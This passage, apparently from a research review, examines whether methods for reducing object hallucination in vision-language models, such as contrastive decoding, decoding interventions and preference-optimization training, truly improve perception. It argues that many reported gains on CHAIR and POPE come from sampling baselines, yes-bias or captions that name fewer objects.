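The constraint explains less of the gain on COCO's random questions. It raised accuracy there from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8%, and most of the remaining gain came with a higher yes rate. Yin and colleagues write that the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding, but this is only partly true at the usual setting. If a model gives the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, the constraint keeps both, and sampling still picks the less likely one 30% of the time.

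ICD's results are even closer to those of the constraint. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA, Yin and colleagues report the same accuracy, F1 and yes rate for both, to the last decimal, in all six sets of questions. Unless this is an error in the tables, the changed instruction had no measurable effect there.

Results on the hallucination subset of MME also suggest that the constraint matters more than the contrast. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 565 with sampling and 577 with VCD without the constraint, a difference well within the variation between runs. When Leng and colleagues tightened the constraint by raising $\beta$ to 0.5, which removes many more tokens, the score with VCD rose to 635.

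### Does the correction target wrong answers?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested for selectivity by examining the internals of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave the model all 9,000 COCO questions from POPE's three versions. With greedy decoding, it answered "yes" to 3,453 of the 4,500 questions about objects in the image and 257 of the 4,500 about absent objects.

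For each of these "yes" answers, they measured how far contrastive decoding moved the score of "yes" relative to "no." A selective correction should push hallucinated answers away from "yes" more than correct ones. They summarized this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer is pushed further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A correction unrelated to hallucination would have an AUC of 0.5.

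| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.52 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.69 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's confidence interval includes 0.5, and VCD made 96.5% of the hallucinated answers more strongly "yes." ICD moved the scores in the right direction on average, but only slightly. The median gap between "yes" and "no" was 3.16, about 19 times ICD's average shift on hallucinated answers.

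A low AUC could also mean that the test is too crude to detect a selective effect. Bendre and colleagues checked this with an artificial correction based on how likely each object was to be absent, which they estimated from the model's internal activity. This correction reached an AUC of about 0.88, which suggests that the test can detect a selective effect. The estimate also shows that the model's middle layers contain much of the information a selective correction would need.

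This test leaves out questions that the model first answered "no," but VCD mostly changes "no" to "yes." In a second test, which covers all 9,000 questions, Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's varying correction with a constant added to the "yes" score on every question. The constant contains no information about any image. In the next table, the third column uses the method's own average shift as the constant, and the false "yes" rates are again calculated.

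| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with its average as a constant | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.5% | – | 5.7% |
| VCD | 85.0% | 86.5% | 13.2% |
| ICD | 85.0% | 84.9% | 5.0% |
| SID | 85.9% | 86.4% | 8.4% |

For VCD and SID, replacing the real corrections with their average improved accuracy. The best constant for the VCD run, 0.84, reached 86.86% accuracy, higher than all three contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant using the same questions, which favors it slightly, but they didn't tune the averages in the third column. On POPE, the variation in VCD's corrections from question to question lowered accuracy overall.

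SID is less clear-cut. Its AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so its correction contains some information about which answers are wrong. But it still pushes most hallucinated answers further toward "yes," though less strongly than it pushes correct ones.

### Greedy decoding and random noise in captions

When a model writes a caption, contrastive decoding can't benefit from a bias toward "yes", but a weak baseline can still make it look better. Bendre and colleagues compared CHAIRs scores for captions that three models wrote for 500 COCO images. The contrastive methods and the constraint-only run all used sampling with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

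| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on every model. Its lead over SID on LLaVA-1.5 was only nine captions, which could easily be chance. On the two newer models, though, the constraint alone did better than either contrastive method, which suggests the contrast made captions worse.

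The table compares sampled contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how contrastive decoding performs under the greedy rule. Yin and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIRs was 21.6% with plain greedy decoding, 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. VCD and SID also scored worse than plain greedy decoding on MME's perception questions and on LLaVA-Bench, a judge-scored test.

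Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with random noise of the same average and spread, keeping the constraint. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. It was 51.5% with noise matched to SID and 51.8% with SID itself. They didn't include ICD in either of these caption tests.

They also recorded whether the methods raised or lowered the scores of individual object words. On every model, all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated words more often than they lowered them. But this covers only the words that the model went on to write, which biases the count toward raised scores because a word with a raised score is more likely to be written. When they looked at the ten most probable tokens at each step instead, the scores of real and hallucinated objects still mostly moved in the same direction.

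A method's effect on hallucinated words has to be compared with its effect on real ones, because adding the same amount to every token's score changes nothing. A method can therefore help even if it raises the scores of hallucinated words, as long as it raises those of real ones more. SID did favor real objects in this way. Among the ten most probable tokens, its average change was +0.51 for real objects and −0.19 for hallucinated ones on LLaVA-1.5, +0.57 and +0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL, and +1.08 and +0.43 on InternVL3. VCD and ICD showed no such consistent difference. These averages are only suggestive because they pool many points in the captions, and SID's captions were still worse than those from greedy decoding.

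### Do other contrastive methods do better?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism but find that some contrastive methods do favor objects that are in the image. Their test names five objects, only one of which is in the image, and asks the model to pick that one, so a bias toward "yes" can't help. They tested 2,000 COCO images, put the options in five different orders for each, and counted an image as correct if the model was right in at least three.

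Besides the three methods above, they tested AvisC, whose impaired run keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. The last column shows how often the correction favored the real object over the absent ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B | Favored the real object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% | – |
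| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% | 41.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% | 93.6% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% | 74.7% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% | 98.3% |

VCD lowered accuracy on all four models, while SID and AvisC raised it on all four. This is the best evidence that the case against VCD doesn't apply to every contrastive method.

However, the baseline is again sampling. If the impaired run scores the candidate objects about equally, subtracting its scores roughly doubles the gaps between the normal run's scores. Sampling then picks the top option more often, as greedy decoding always does. The correction would also count as favoring the real object whenever the normal run already scored that object higher than the alternatives. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how often these methods change a wrong first choice into a right one.

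In Chen and colleagues' POPE results, AvisC raised correct "yes" answers on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A lower threshold for "yes" can't explain both improvements. But greedy decoding did better in Bendre and colleagues' study, with 76.7% correct and 5.7% false "yes" answers on the same kind of 9,000-question set.

InstructBLIP may also be an exception, even for VCD. On COCO's random questions, Leng and colleagues' figures imply that VCD lowered its false "yes" rate from about 18% to 10%, with almost no change in correct "yes" answers. Wang and colleagues' figures for ICD imply a drop to 7% or 8%. Both papers compare with sampling, and neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested this model. However, Leng and colleagues give identical COCO results, including standard deviations, for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of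 InstructBLIP with VCD, so one set is probably a copying error.

The same questions apply to later methods. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) subtracts scores based on shallow visual features from scores based on deep ones. It reports large gains on POPE over regular decoding and VCD, and suggests that the models' low recall comes from a learned bias toward "no." With such models, adding a constant to the "yes" score could also improve results, so the method needs to beat the best such constant as well as greedy decoding.

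*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a less biased yes rate without using contrastive decoding, but changing the threshold for answering yes could alone produce that result.

The evidence against VCD is strong for LLaVA-1.5 and weaker for other models. Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen-VL-Chat on POPE, where VCD raised accuracy on COCO's random questions from 85.9% to 87.7%, while false "yes" answers rose only from about 1.9% to 2.9%. Bendre and colleagues analyzed individual answers only for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the newer models in their caption results had at most eight billion parameters. None of these experiments tested preference optimization or other retraining methods, which could improve recognition in ways that a change to decoding can't.

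## Do better caption scores mean less fabrication or fewer objects named?

A model can lower its CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects, without recognizing them any better. Leaving an object out can never raise CHAIRs, and it lowers CHAIRi if the omitted objects are wrong more often than the remaining ones. The omitted objects usually are wrong more often, because captions tend to begin with the obvious objects.

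Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, examined 1,500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions of about three sentences each. In the first sentences, 4.1% of the objects named were absent from the image. The share rose to 6.8% in the second sentences, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth on. If the model had stopped after one sentence, its CHAIRi would have been 4.1% instead of 7.1%.

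Their mitigation method uses this pattern. The model writes its caption as usual, and the method always keeps the first sentence. It then checks each later sentence by comparing how probable its words are with the image and with a blank input. If the image makes too little difference, the method discards that sentence and everything after it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 21.9% to 10.9% and CHAIRi from 7.1% to 5.8%.

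To check that the captions kept their content, the paper compares them with COCO's human captions, using measures such as SPICE. The SPICE score rose slightly, from 21.4 to 22.2. But COCO's human captions are short, so these measures barely change when a caption loses detail. At the strictest setting tested, CHAIRi was 4.2%, almost the same as for first sentences alone, so the method must have cut most captions to about one sentence. Even then, SPICE was 21.3.

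A method that prevents early errors in a caption could lower CHAIR without reducing coverage. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention (2025)*, removing hallucinated objects from a caption's second sentence led the model to name fewer absent objects and more real ones in the rest. We can tell whether a lower CHAIR score comes from less fabrication or from naming fewer objects only if the paper also reports coverage.

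### Training a model to stop sooner

A VLM ends its caption with an end-of-text token, which it can choose at any step instead of another token. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that overly detailed training captions teach models to keep writing after they have described everything they can recognize. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the end-of-text token wherever the training caption continues. Yue and colleagues removed that penalty but still trained the model to stop where the training captions end.

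They first checked that the image affects when a model stops writing. Adding noise to the image made LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to stop, and adding a second image made it less likely. This fits Zheng and colleagues' account, in which a model invents objects once it runs out of ones it can recognize.

The table shows the results after a short period of training on detailed captions.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
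|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

The original LLaVA-7B is the clearest case of naming fewer objects. Its CHAIRs fell by more than eight points, but the objects it named were wrong almost as often as before. MiniGPT-v2, by contrast, lost no coverage.

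Yue and colleagues counted the objects that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B named and the retrained version left out. Of these, 244 were hallucinated and 93 were real, so about 72% of the omissions removed an error. They call the loss of coverage a "beneficial compromise." Cutting a fixed share from the end of every caption also reduced hallucination, but with a worse trade-off against coverage, so it helps to choose the stopping point for each image. The retrained model's accuracy on POPE stayed at about 87%, so there is no sign that it recognized objects better.

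### Six methods that change decoding

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for the same trade-off in six methods that don't require retraining the VLM. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to the image, while CEI and AFTER change its internal activations as it generates text. Fazli's group developed CAAC and CEI. The researchers tested the methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and used 500 COCO images for CHAIR.

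| Method | CHAIRs, LLaVA-NeXT | Coverage, LLaVA-NeXT | CHAIRs, LLaVA-1.5 | Coverage, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 33.0% | 64.7% | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 42.6% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 40.8% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 82.2% |
| AGLA | 29.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| CEI | 30.6% | 64.5% | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| AFTER | 25.8% | 62.9% | 39.6% | 76.5% |

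On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs correlated with coverage at 0.73 across these seven settings. On AMBER, the share of captions with a hallucination correlated with coverage at 0.70. The next table adds the same correlations for the other two models, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correlation on CHAIR | Correlation on AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
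| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.20 |

With seven points, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero, so neither LLaVA-NeXT correlation is significant. The 0.73 falls to about 0.47 without VCD, which raised both hallucination and coverage. The trade-off is clearest for LLaVA-1.5 and almost disappears for InstructBLIP on AMBER.

On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC and CEI kept coverage on CHAIR while lowering CHAIRs by two or three points, which is only 12 to 15 captions out of 500. CEI's CHAIRi rose from 9.1% to 9.8%. On LLaVA-1.5, both methods reduced hallucination much more, but CAAC lost 5 points of coverage and CEI lost 11.

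AFTER is an exception on AMBER. With LLaVA-1.5, it raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4% and slightly lowered the share of captions with a hallucination, from 31.3% to 30.3%. But AFTER includes a small network that Fazli and colleagues trained on AMBER data, so this result may not extend to other images. On CHAIR, AFTER reduced coverage with all three models. Its LLaVA-NeXT captions were longer than the originals (216 tokens against 173) but named fewer of the objects in the image.

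Fazli and colleagues also ran MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions meant to require the image. Naming fewer objects can't improve a multiple-choice score, so gains here would be better evidence of improved perception. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models, and accuracy on questions about fine visual detail fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method. But the original models scored only 32% to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and there were just 250 questions of each type. The MMStar results show no general improvement, but with models this weak the test could easily miss a small one.

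A correlation between hallucination and coverage does not show whether a method reduces hallucination more than naming fewer objects would. To determine that, we would need to know how much the original model would hallucinate if it simply named fewer objects.

### Four retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) made that comparison for preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favors the better one. Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that differ mainly in where the pairs come from. RLAIF-V uses feedback from openly available AI models. CSR has the model score its own answers, aided by a measure of how well text matches an image. HA-DPO inserts hallucinations into the answers that the model should learn to avoid.

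The fourth version, CHAIR-DPO, uses CHAIRi itself. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) have LLaVA write two answers about an image, use an object detector to list what the image contains, and label the answer with the lower CHAIRi as preferred. This choice doesn't reward coverage, so an answer that names one real object beats an answer that names nine real objects and one false one.

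Lee had the original model and the four retrained versions describe 500 COCO images in detail, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model | CHAIRi | Coverage | Words | Object categories per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
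| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four retrained versions hallucinate less than the original model by CHAIRi and name fewer of the objects in the image. Lee also calculated an F1 score that counts each object category once per caption and gives precision and coverage equal weight. The original model had an F1 of 76.9, and the retrained versions ranged from 75.7 to 78.7. None of these differences was statistically significant.

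### Comparing models at equal coverage

To find out how much of the gain simple caution would produce, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant, or bias, to the score of the end-of-text token at each step. For example, if the best next word after the third sentence scores 2 points higher than the end-of-text token, the model normally continues, but with a bias of 3 it stops there.

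Greedy decoding picks the same words with or without the bias until the end-of-text token scores highest, so each biased caption is the original caption with its end cut off. Lee could generate the captions once and calculate where each possible bias would cut them, which gives a curve of hallucination against coverage for the original model.

Let $H$ be CHAIRi. The raw gain is the usual before-and-after difference:

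$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H(\text{original}) - H(\text{retrained})$$

For the gain at equal coverage, the original model stops early enough to match the retrained model's coverage:

$$\Delta_{\text{equal}} = H(\text{original, stopped early}) - H(\text{retrained})$$

The share of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces is then

$$s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{equal}}}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

RLAIF-V lowers the original model's CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, a raw gain of 11.0 points. Stopping the original model early enough to give it about the same coverage as RLAIF-V lowers its CHAIRi to 7.7%, which reproduces 61% of the raw gain. The gain at equal coverage is the remaining 4.3 points.

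Lee chose the bias on one half of the images and measured the result on the other half, then repeated the comparison on 500 different COCO images.

| Version | Raw gain | Gain at equal coverage | Share from stopping | Raw gain, new images | Gain at equal coverage, new images | Share from stopping, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 | 4.3 | 61% | 11.9 | 5.0 | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 | 2.4 | 77% | 11.8 | 4.6 | 61% |
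| CSR | 8.9 | 1.3 | 86% | 9.6 | 2.5 | 74% |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 | −1.5 | 164% | 4.2 | 1.1 | 74% |

For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, stopping early reproduces between 58% and 86% of the gain. The rest is a reduction in fabrication at the same coverage, although the 95% interval for CSR on the first set of images just includes zero. HA-DPO's raw gain is too small to calculate a meaningful share, and it shows no clear sign of a gain at equal coverage.

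The shares also depend on the benchmark. On AMBER, stopping reproduces 64% of CHAIR-DPO's gain and all of CSR's, but only 20% of RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V lost 1.8 points of coverage there, compared with 12.1 on COCO, so most of its AMBER gain can't come from naming fewer objects.

The original model can also do better than stopping early. When asked for a brief description, it had a CHAIRi of 11.5% at 79.0% coverage, compared with 13.2% for early stopping at the same coverage. The difference could be due to chance on CHAIR, but it was significant on AMBER. A better form of caution might therefore reproduce more of the gain than these shares suggest.

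We can roughly apply the same test to the decoding methods in Fazli and colleagues' study, because both studies used the same prompt and token limit with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | CHAIRi | Coverage | CHAIRi with early stopping | Coverage with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTER | 10.5% | 76.5% | 10.6% | 76.4% |
| CAAC | 12.1% | 74.4% | 10.6% | 76.4% |
| CEI | 9.5% | 68.6% | 7.7% | 67.9% |

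None of the three methods did clearly better than stopping the original model early, and CAAC and CEI seem to have done worse. The comparison is approximate because the two studies drew different images. The difference in images alone changed the original model's CHAIRi by 1.5 points between Lee's two sets.

### Why caption length doesn't reveal the loss

When Lee matched the models by word count, as length-controlled comparisons do, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the gain. The retrained models still write long captions. RLAIF-V's are longer than the original model's, so the original's can't be cut to match, and the whole 11-point gain counts as better captions in a comparison at equal length. At equal coverage, the retrained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's.

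Early stopping therefore reproduces much of the score, but it doesn't explain how the retrained models reach it. Those models write almost as much as before, or more, while mentioning about one fewer object category.

Lee tested whether the retrained models had lost coverage because they stopped too soon. Lee made them write longer by putting a negative bias on the end-of-text token, which should have restored the coverage if early stopping was the cause.

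| Version | Words | Object categories per caption | Lost coverage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2.16 → 2.17 | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 2.06 → 2.13 | 9% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 4% |

CHAIR-DPO's captions grew by half, which added 989 object mentions, but only 38 of these named a category that the caption didn't already contain. In one case, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake. HA-DPO had lost little coverage and recovered more than half of that loss.

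The missing objects weren't especially hard to recognize. The original model's captions of the same images named almost half of the categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed.

### A limit on tokens isn't a limit on objects

Some researchers control for length by giving every method the same maximum number of tokens. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) did this in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* for a method that changes 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the model uses. Among the heads whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, they selected those that most affected the probability of these words when switched off. They then trained only these heads to prefer COCO's human captions over the model's own hallucinated ones. During decoding, the method also lowers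 the scores of object words whenever the heads pay little attention to the image.

On 400 COCO images, CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6%. Coverage fell from 78% to 70%, and the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30.

| Token limit | CHAIRs, original | CHAIRs, with method | CHAIRi, original | CHAIRi, with method | Words, original | Words, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
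| 64 | 28.0% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 9.2% | 84.2 | 43.7 |

With a limit of 64 tokens, the method still lowered CHAIRs by 23% and CHAIRi by about 15% in relative terms. With 128 tokens, the relative reduction in CHAIRs was 58%. Sandhu and colleagues take this as evidence that cutting captions off at a maximum length doesn't fully explain the gain. But they acknowledge that their captions were still shorter at every limit, and they call a comparison at equal length, with human ratings of quality, the most important missing control.

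The gain is larger at 128 tokens only because the original model's captions got longer and less accurate, while the method's CHAIRs stayed the same. A method that simply wrote short captions would produce the same pattern.

The captions are closer in length when the original model is limited to 64 tokens and the method to 128, averaging 49.5 and 43.7 words respectively. The method still has the lower CHAIRs (21.5% against 28.0%) and CHAIRi (9.2% against 10.7%). By this comparison, shortening the original captions accounts for roughly 80% of the method's gain at 128 tokens on both scores. The remaining difference in CHAIRi is small enough to be chance.

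A second control shows that the choice of heads matters. On 200 other images, training the selected heads lowered CHAIRs to 10.0%, while the same training on randomly chosen heads left it at 40.0%, about the same as the original model's score. The selected heads clearly influence how many wrong objects the model names, but they could do so by making it more accurate or just more cautious. Sandhu and colleagues don't claim that the control shows which.

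### Methods that report stable coverage

Some training methods appear to reduce hallucination without this cost. Compagnoni and colleagues collected AMBER results for many methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, including these:

| Method | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| REVERSE | 10.2% | 26.9% |
| CHAIR-DPO, strongest setting | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO, mildest setting | 18.4% | 48.7% |
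| MFPO | 22.5% | 55.7% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |

REVERSE produces the fewest captions with a hallucination, but it names about half as many of the objects in the images as the original model does. Letting CHAIR-DPO training move the model further from its original behavior lowers both hallucination and coverage, the share of objects in the image that the caption names. MFPO reduced hallucination and increased coverage, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

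*MCM-DPO (2025)* reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.6. The share of AMBER captions with a hallucination fell by a relative 42.6%, to 27.9%, while coverage stayed the same or rose slightly. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han and colleagues report comparable coverage after training models on preferences derived from the models' own yes/no answers. Their version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less when writing at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%.

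Early stopping can't explain gains that come with stable coverage. But coverage that is stable on AMBER can still fall on other datasets, as RLAIF-V's much larger loss on COCO shows. *RLAIF-V (2024)* reports an 80.7% relative reduction in hallucination for LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench, a CHAIR-style test, and cites MMStar scores as evidence that performance on other tasks wasn't sacrificed. MMStar is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure how many objects a model leaves out of a description.

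### Is it better to say less when unsure?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a model should leave out what it isn't sure of. Most of the omitted objects aren't in the image. Yue and colleagues found that 28% of them were. Lee listed the categories that only the original model had named in a second set of images, and about 40% were present.

Whether leaving out doubtful objects helps depends on what the reader needs. If a fraction $p$ of them are real, naming them is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct mention is more than $(1-p)/p$ times the harm of a false one. The ratio is about 2.6 when 28% are real and 1.5 when 40% are. Someone who relies on captions to find out whether there is a car nearby might well want doubtful objects named at these rates, while someone who wants a caption for a photo archive probably wouldn't. Rohrbach and colleagues noted that visually impaired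 readers also disagree about this.

Naming fewer objects can be a benefit, because a caption with fewer false objects contains less fabrication. But it is different from perceiving the image more accurately, and users can get much of the benefit without retraining the model, by asking for a brief description or stopping generation early.

Signal detection theory can distinguish less fabrication from naming fewer objects. We can infer from Lee's figures that an image contains on average about 2.9 of COCO's 80 categories, which lets us estimate how often each model names a category that is present and how often it names one that is absent. A higher criterion $c$ means that the model needs stronger evidence before naming an object.

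| Model | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.15 | 0.72 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| CSR | 3.14 | 1.16 |
| HA-DPO | 3.13 | 0.85 |

The threshold rose for all four retrained versions. Sensitivity rose a little for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO and not at all for the other two. On Lee's second set of images, sensitivity rose by only about 0.1 for both RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO. These estimates assume that the evidence for objects follows normal distributions, as in the theory, but they agree with Lee's finding that most of the gain disappears at equal coverage. RLAIF-V also answers "yes" less often on POPE, as a model with a higher threshold would.

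Lee also tested whether the retrained models rely on the image when they avoid a false object. Lee gave each model the original model's captions and measured how much less probable the object words had become. In RLAIF-V, hallucinated words were typically about 1,000 times less probable than in the original model, and real ones about 15 times less. Most of this gap between hallucinated and real words disappeared when Lee swapped in a different image, so RLAIF-V was using the picture to distinguish them. CHAIR-DPO's much smaller preference for real objects was the same with the wrong image. It may have learned which objects are generally risky to mention, which would lower CHAIRi at equal coverage without improving perception.

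Adding the lost objects back to the captions removes most of the improvement. Lee took the categories that only the original model had named with high confidence and added each to the retrained model's caption in a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." This restored coverage to within a point of the original. For RLAIF-V, the share of named categories that were hallucinated rose from 8.4% to 21.6%, compared with 26.9% for the original model. CHAIR-DPO and CSR were then less than two points better than the original. More than half of the added categories were hallucinated, so checking them better might preserve more of the gain.

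The evidence for a real reduction in object hallucination is therefore strongest for RLAIF-V, even though most of its raw gain on COCO comes with lost coverage. Its captions are 93 words long, against 52 for early-stopped captions with the same coverage. Neither CHAIR nor coverage scores colors, actions or positions, so the extra words could contain useful detail or further fabrication.

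## Does a gain on one kind of benchmark carry over to the others?

RLAIF-V cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, the largest reduction among the four retrained models that Lee compared. The same training lowered POPE accuracy by 3.4 to 5.6 points. If both benchmarks measure fabrication, a method that reduces it should improve both scores and a competent judge's ratings.

This test is fair only if it controls for coverage and answer bias, so Lee compared captions at equal coverage and yes/no answers at an equal yes rate.

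### Lower accuracy, but fewer false "yes" answers

The table averages POPE's random, popular and adversarial versions. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and yes rates that Lee published.

| Model | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 5.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 82.3% | 66.3% | 1.8% |
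| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 4.2% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 85.3% | 74.9% | 4.2% |

RLAIF-V lost accuracy only because it missed more objects. Of the 1,500 questions about present objects in each version, it said "yes" to about 190 fewer than the original model did. Its false "yes" answers in the adversarial version fell from about 132 to 44. Accuracy counts missed and invented objects equally. All four retrained models improved on POPE as well as on CHAIR when judged only by false "yes" answers, which measure fabrication more closely.

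Lee then tested whether RLAIF-V differed from the original model only in its tendency to say "yes." Lee added a constant to the original model's preference for "yes" over "no," using half of the images to choose a value that made its yes rate match RLAIF-V's. Lee then compared the two models on the other half. The adjusted original came within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's accuracy in every version of POPE and gave the same answer to about 97% of the questions. Across all four retrained models, the largest difference in accuracy was 0.8 points.

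RLAIF-V's signal detection threshold for saying an object is present rose by 0.4 to 0.5 on POPE and by about the same amount in captions. Its drop in POPE accuracy comes from this change, and doesn't by itself show that CHAIR and POPE measure different constructs.

Caution doesn't explain all of RLAIF-V's gain on captions, since a gain of 4.3 CHAIRi points remained at equal coverage. On POPE, RLAIF-V had no measurable gain at an equal yes rate, but the comparison could have missed a small one. If sensitivity on POPE had risen by 0.1, as it did on Lee's second set of captions, accuracy at the same yes rate would have risen by only about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Lee's 95% intervals extend to gains of 0.2 to 0.4.

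CHAIR-DPO and CSR are better evidence that training can reduce hallucination in captions without reducing it equally in yes/no answers. Their thresholds for naming an object in a caption rose about as much as RLAIF-V's, but their thresholds for answering "yes" rose by less than 0.1. CSR's CHAIRi fell by almost nine points, while its false "yes" rate fell by less than one point. HA-DPO improved captions much less than CSR did but had a larger effect on false "yes" answers.

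Lee also tested a fifth model, POVID, which changed in the opposite direction. It answered "yes" more often than the original on POPE, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%. But its CHAIRi fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.7%, so a method can improve one score and worsen another even when both are computed from the same captions.

### Listing the objects before answering

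Kaul and colleagues found a method that improved results on both formats without making captions less complete. They changed LLaVA's training data so that each of about 158,000 examples began with a list of objects. The list gave a rough position, such as "bottom left," for objects in the image. It also included six objects marked "absent," chosen because they often appear alongside those present. After training, the model wrote such a list before each description or answer.

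The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 when the training lists came from the labels of COCO and Visual Genome, another annotated image collection. The caption scores come from THRONE.

| Version | Caption precision | Caption coverage | POPE F1 | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 56.4% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 20.1% |
| Trained on lists, but doesn't write one | 79.3% | 76.1% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 17.4% |
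| Trained on lists and writes one first | 86.1% | 77.0% | 86.7% | 83.7% | 9.5% |

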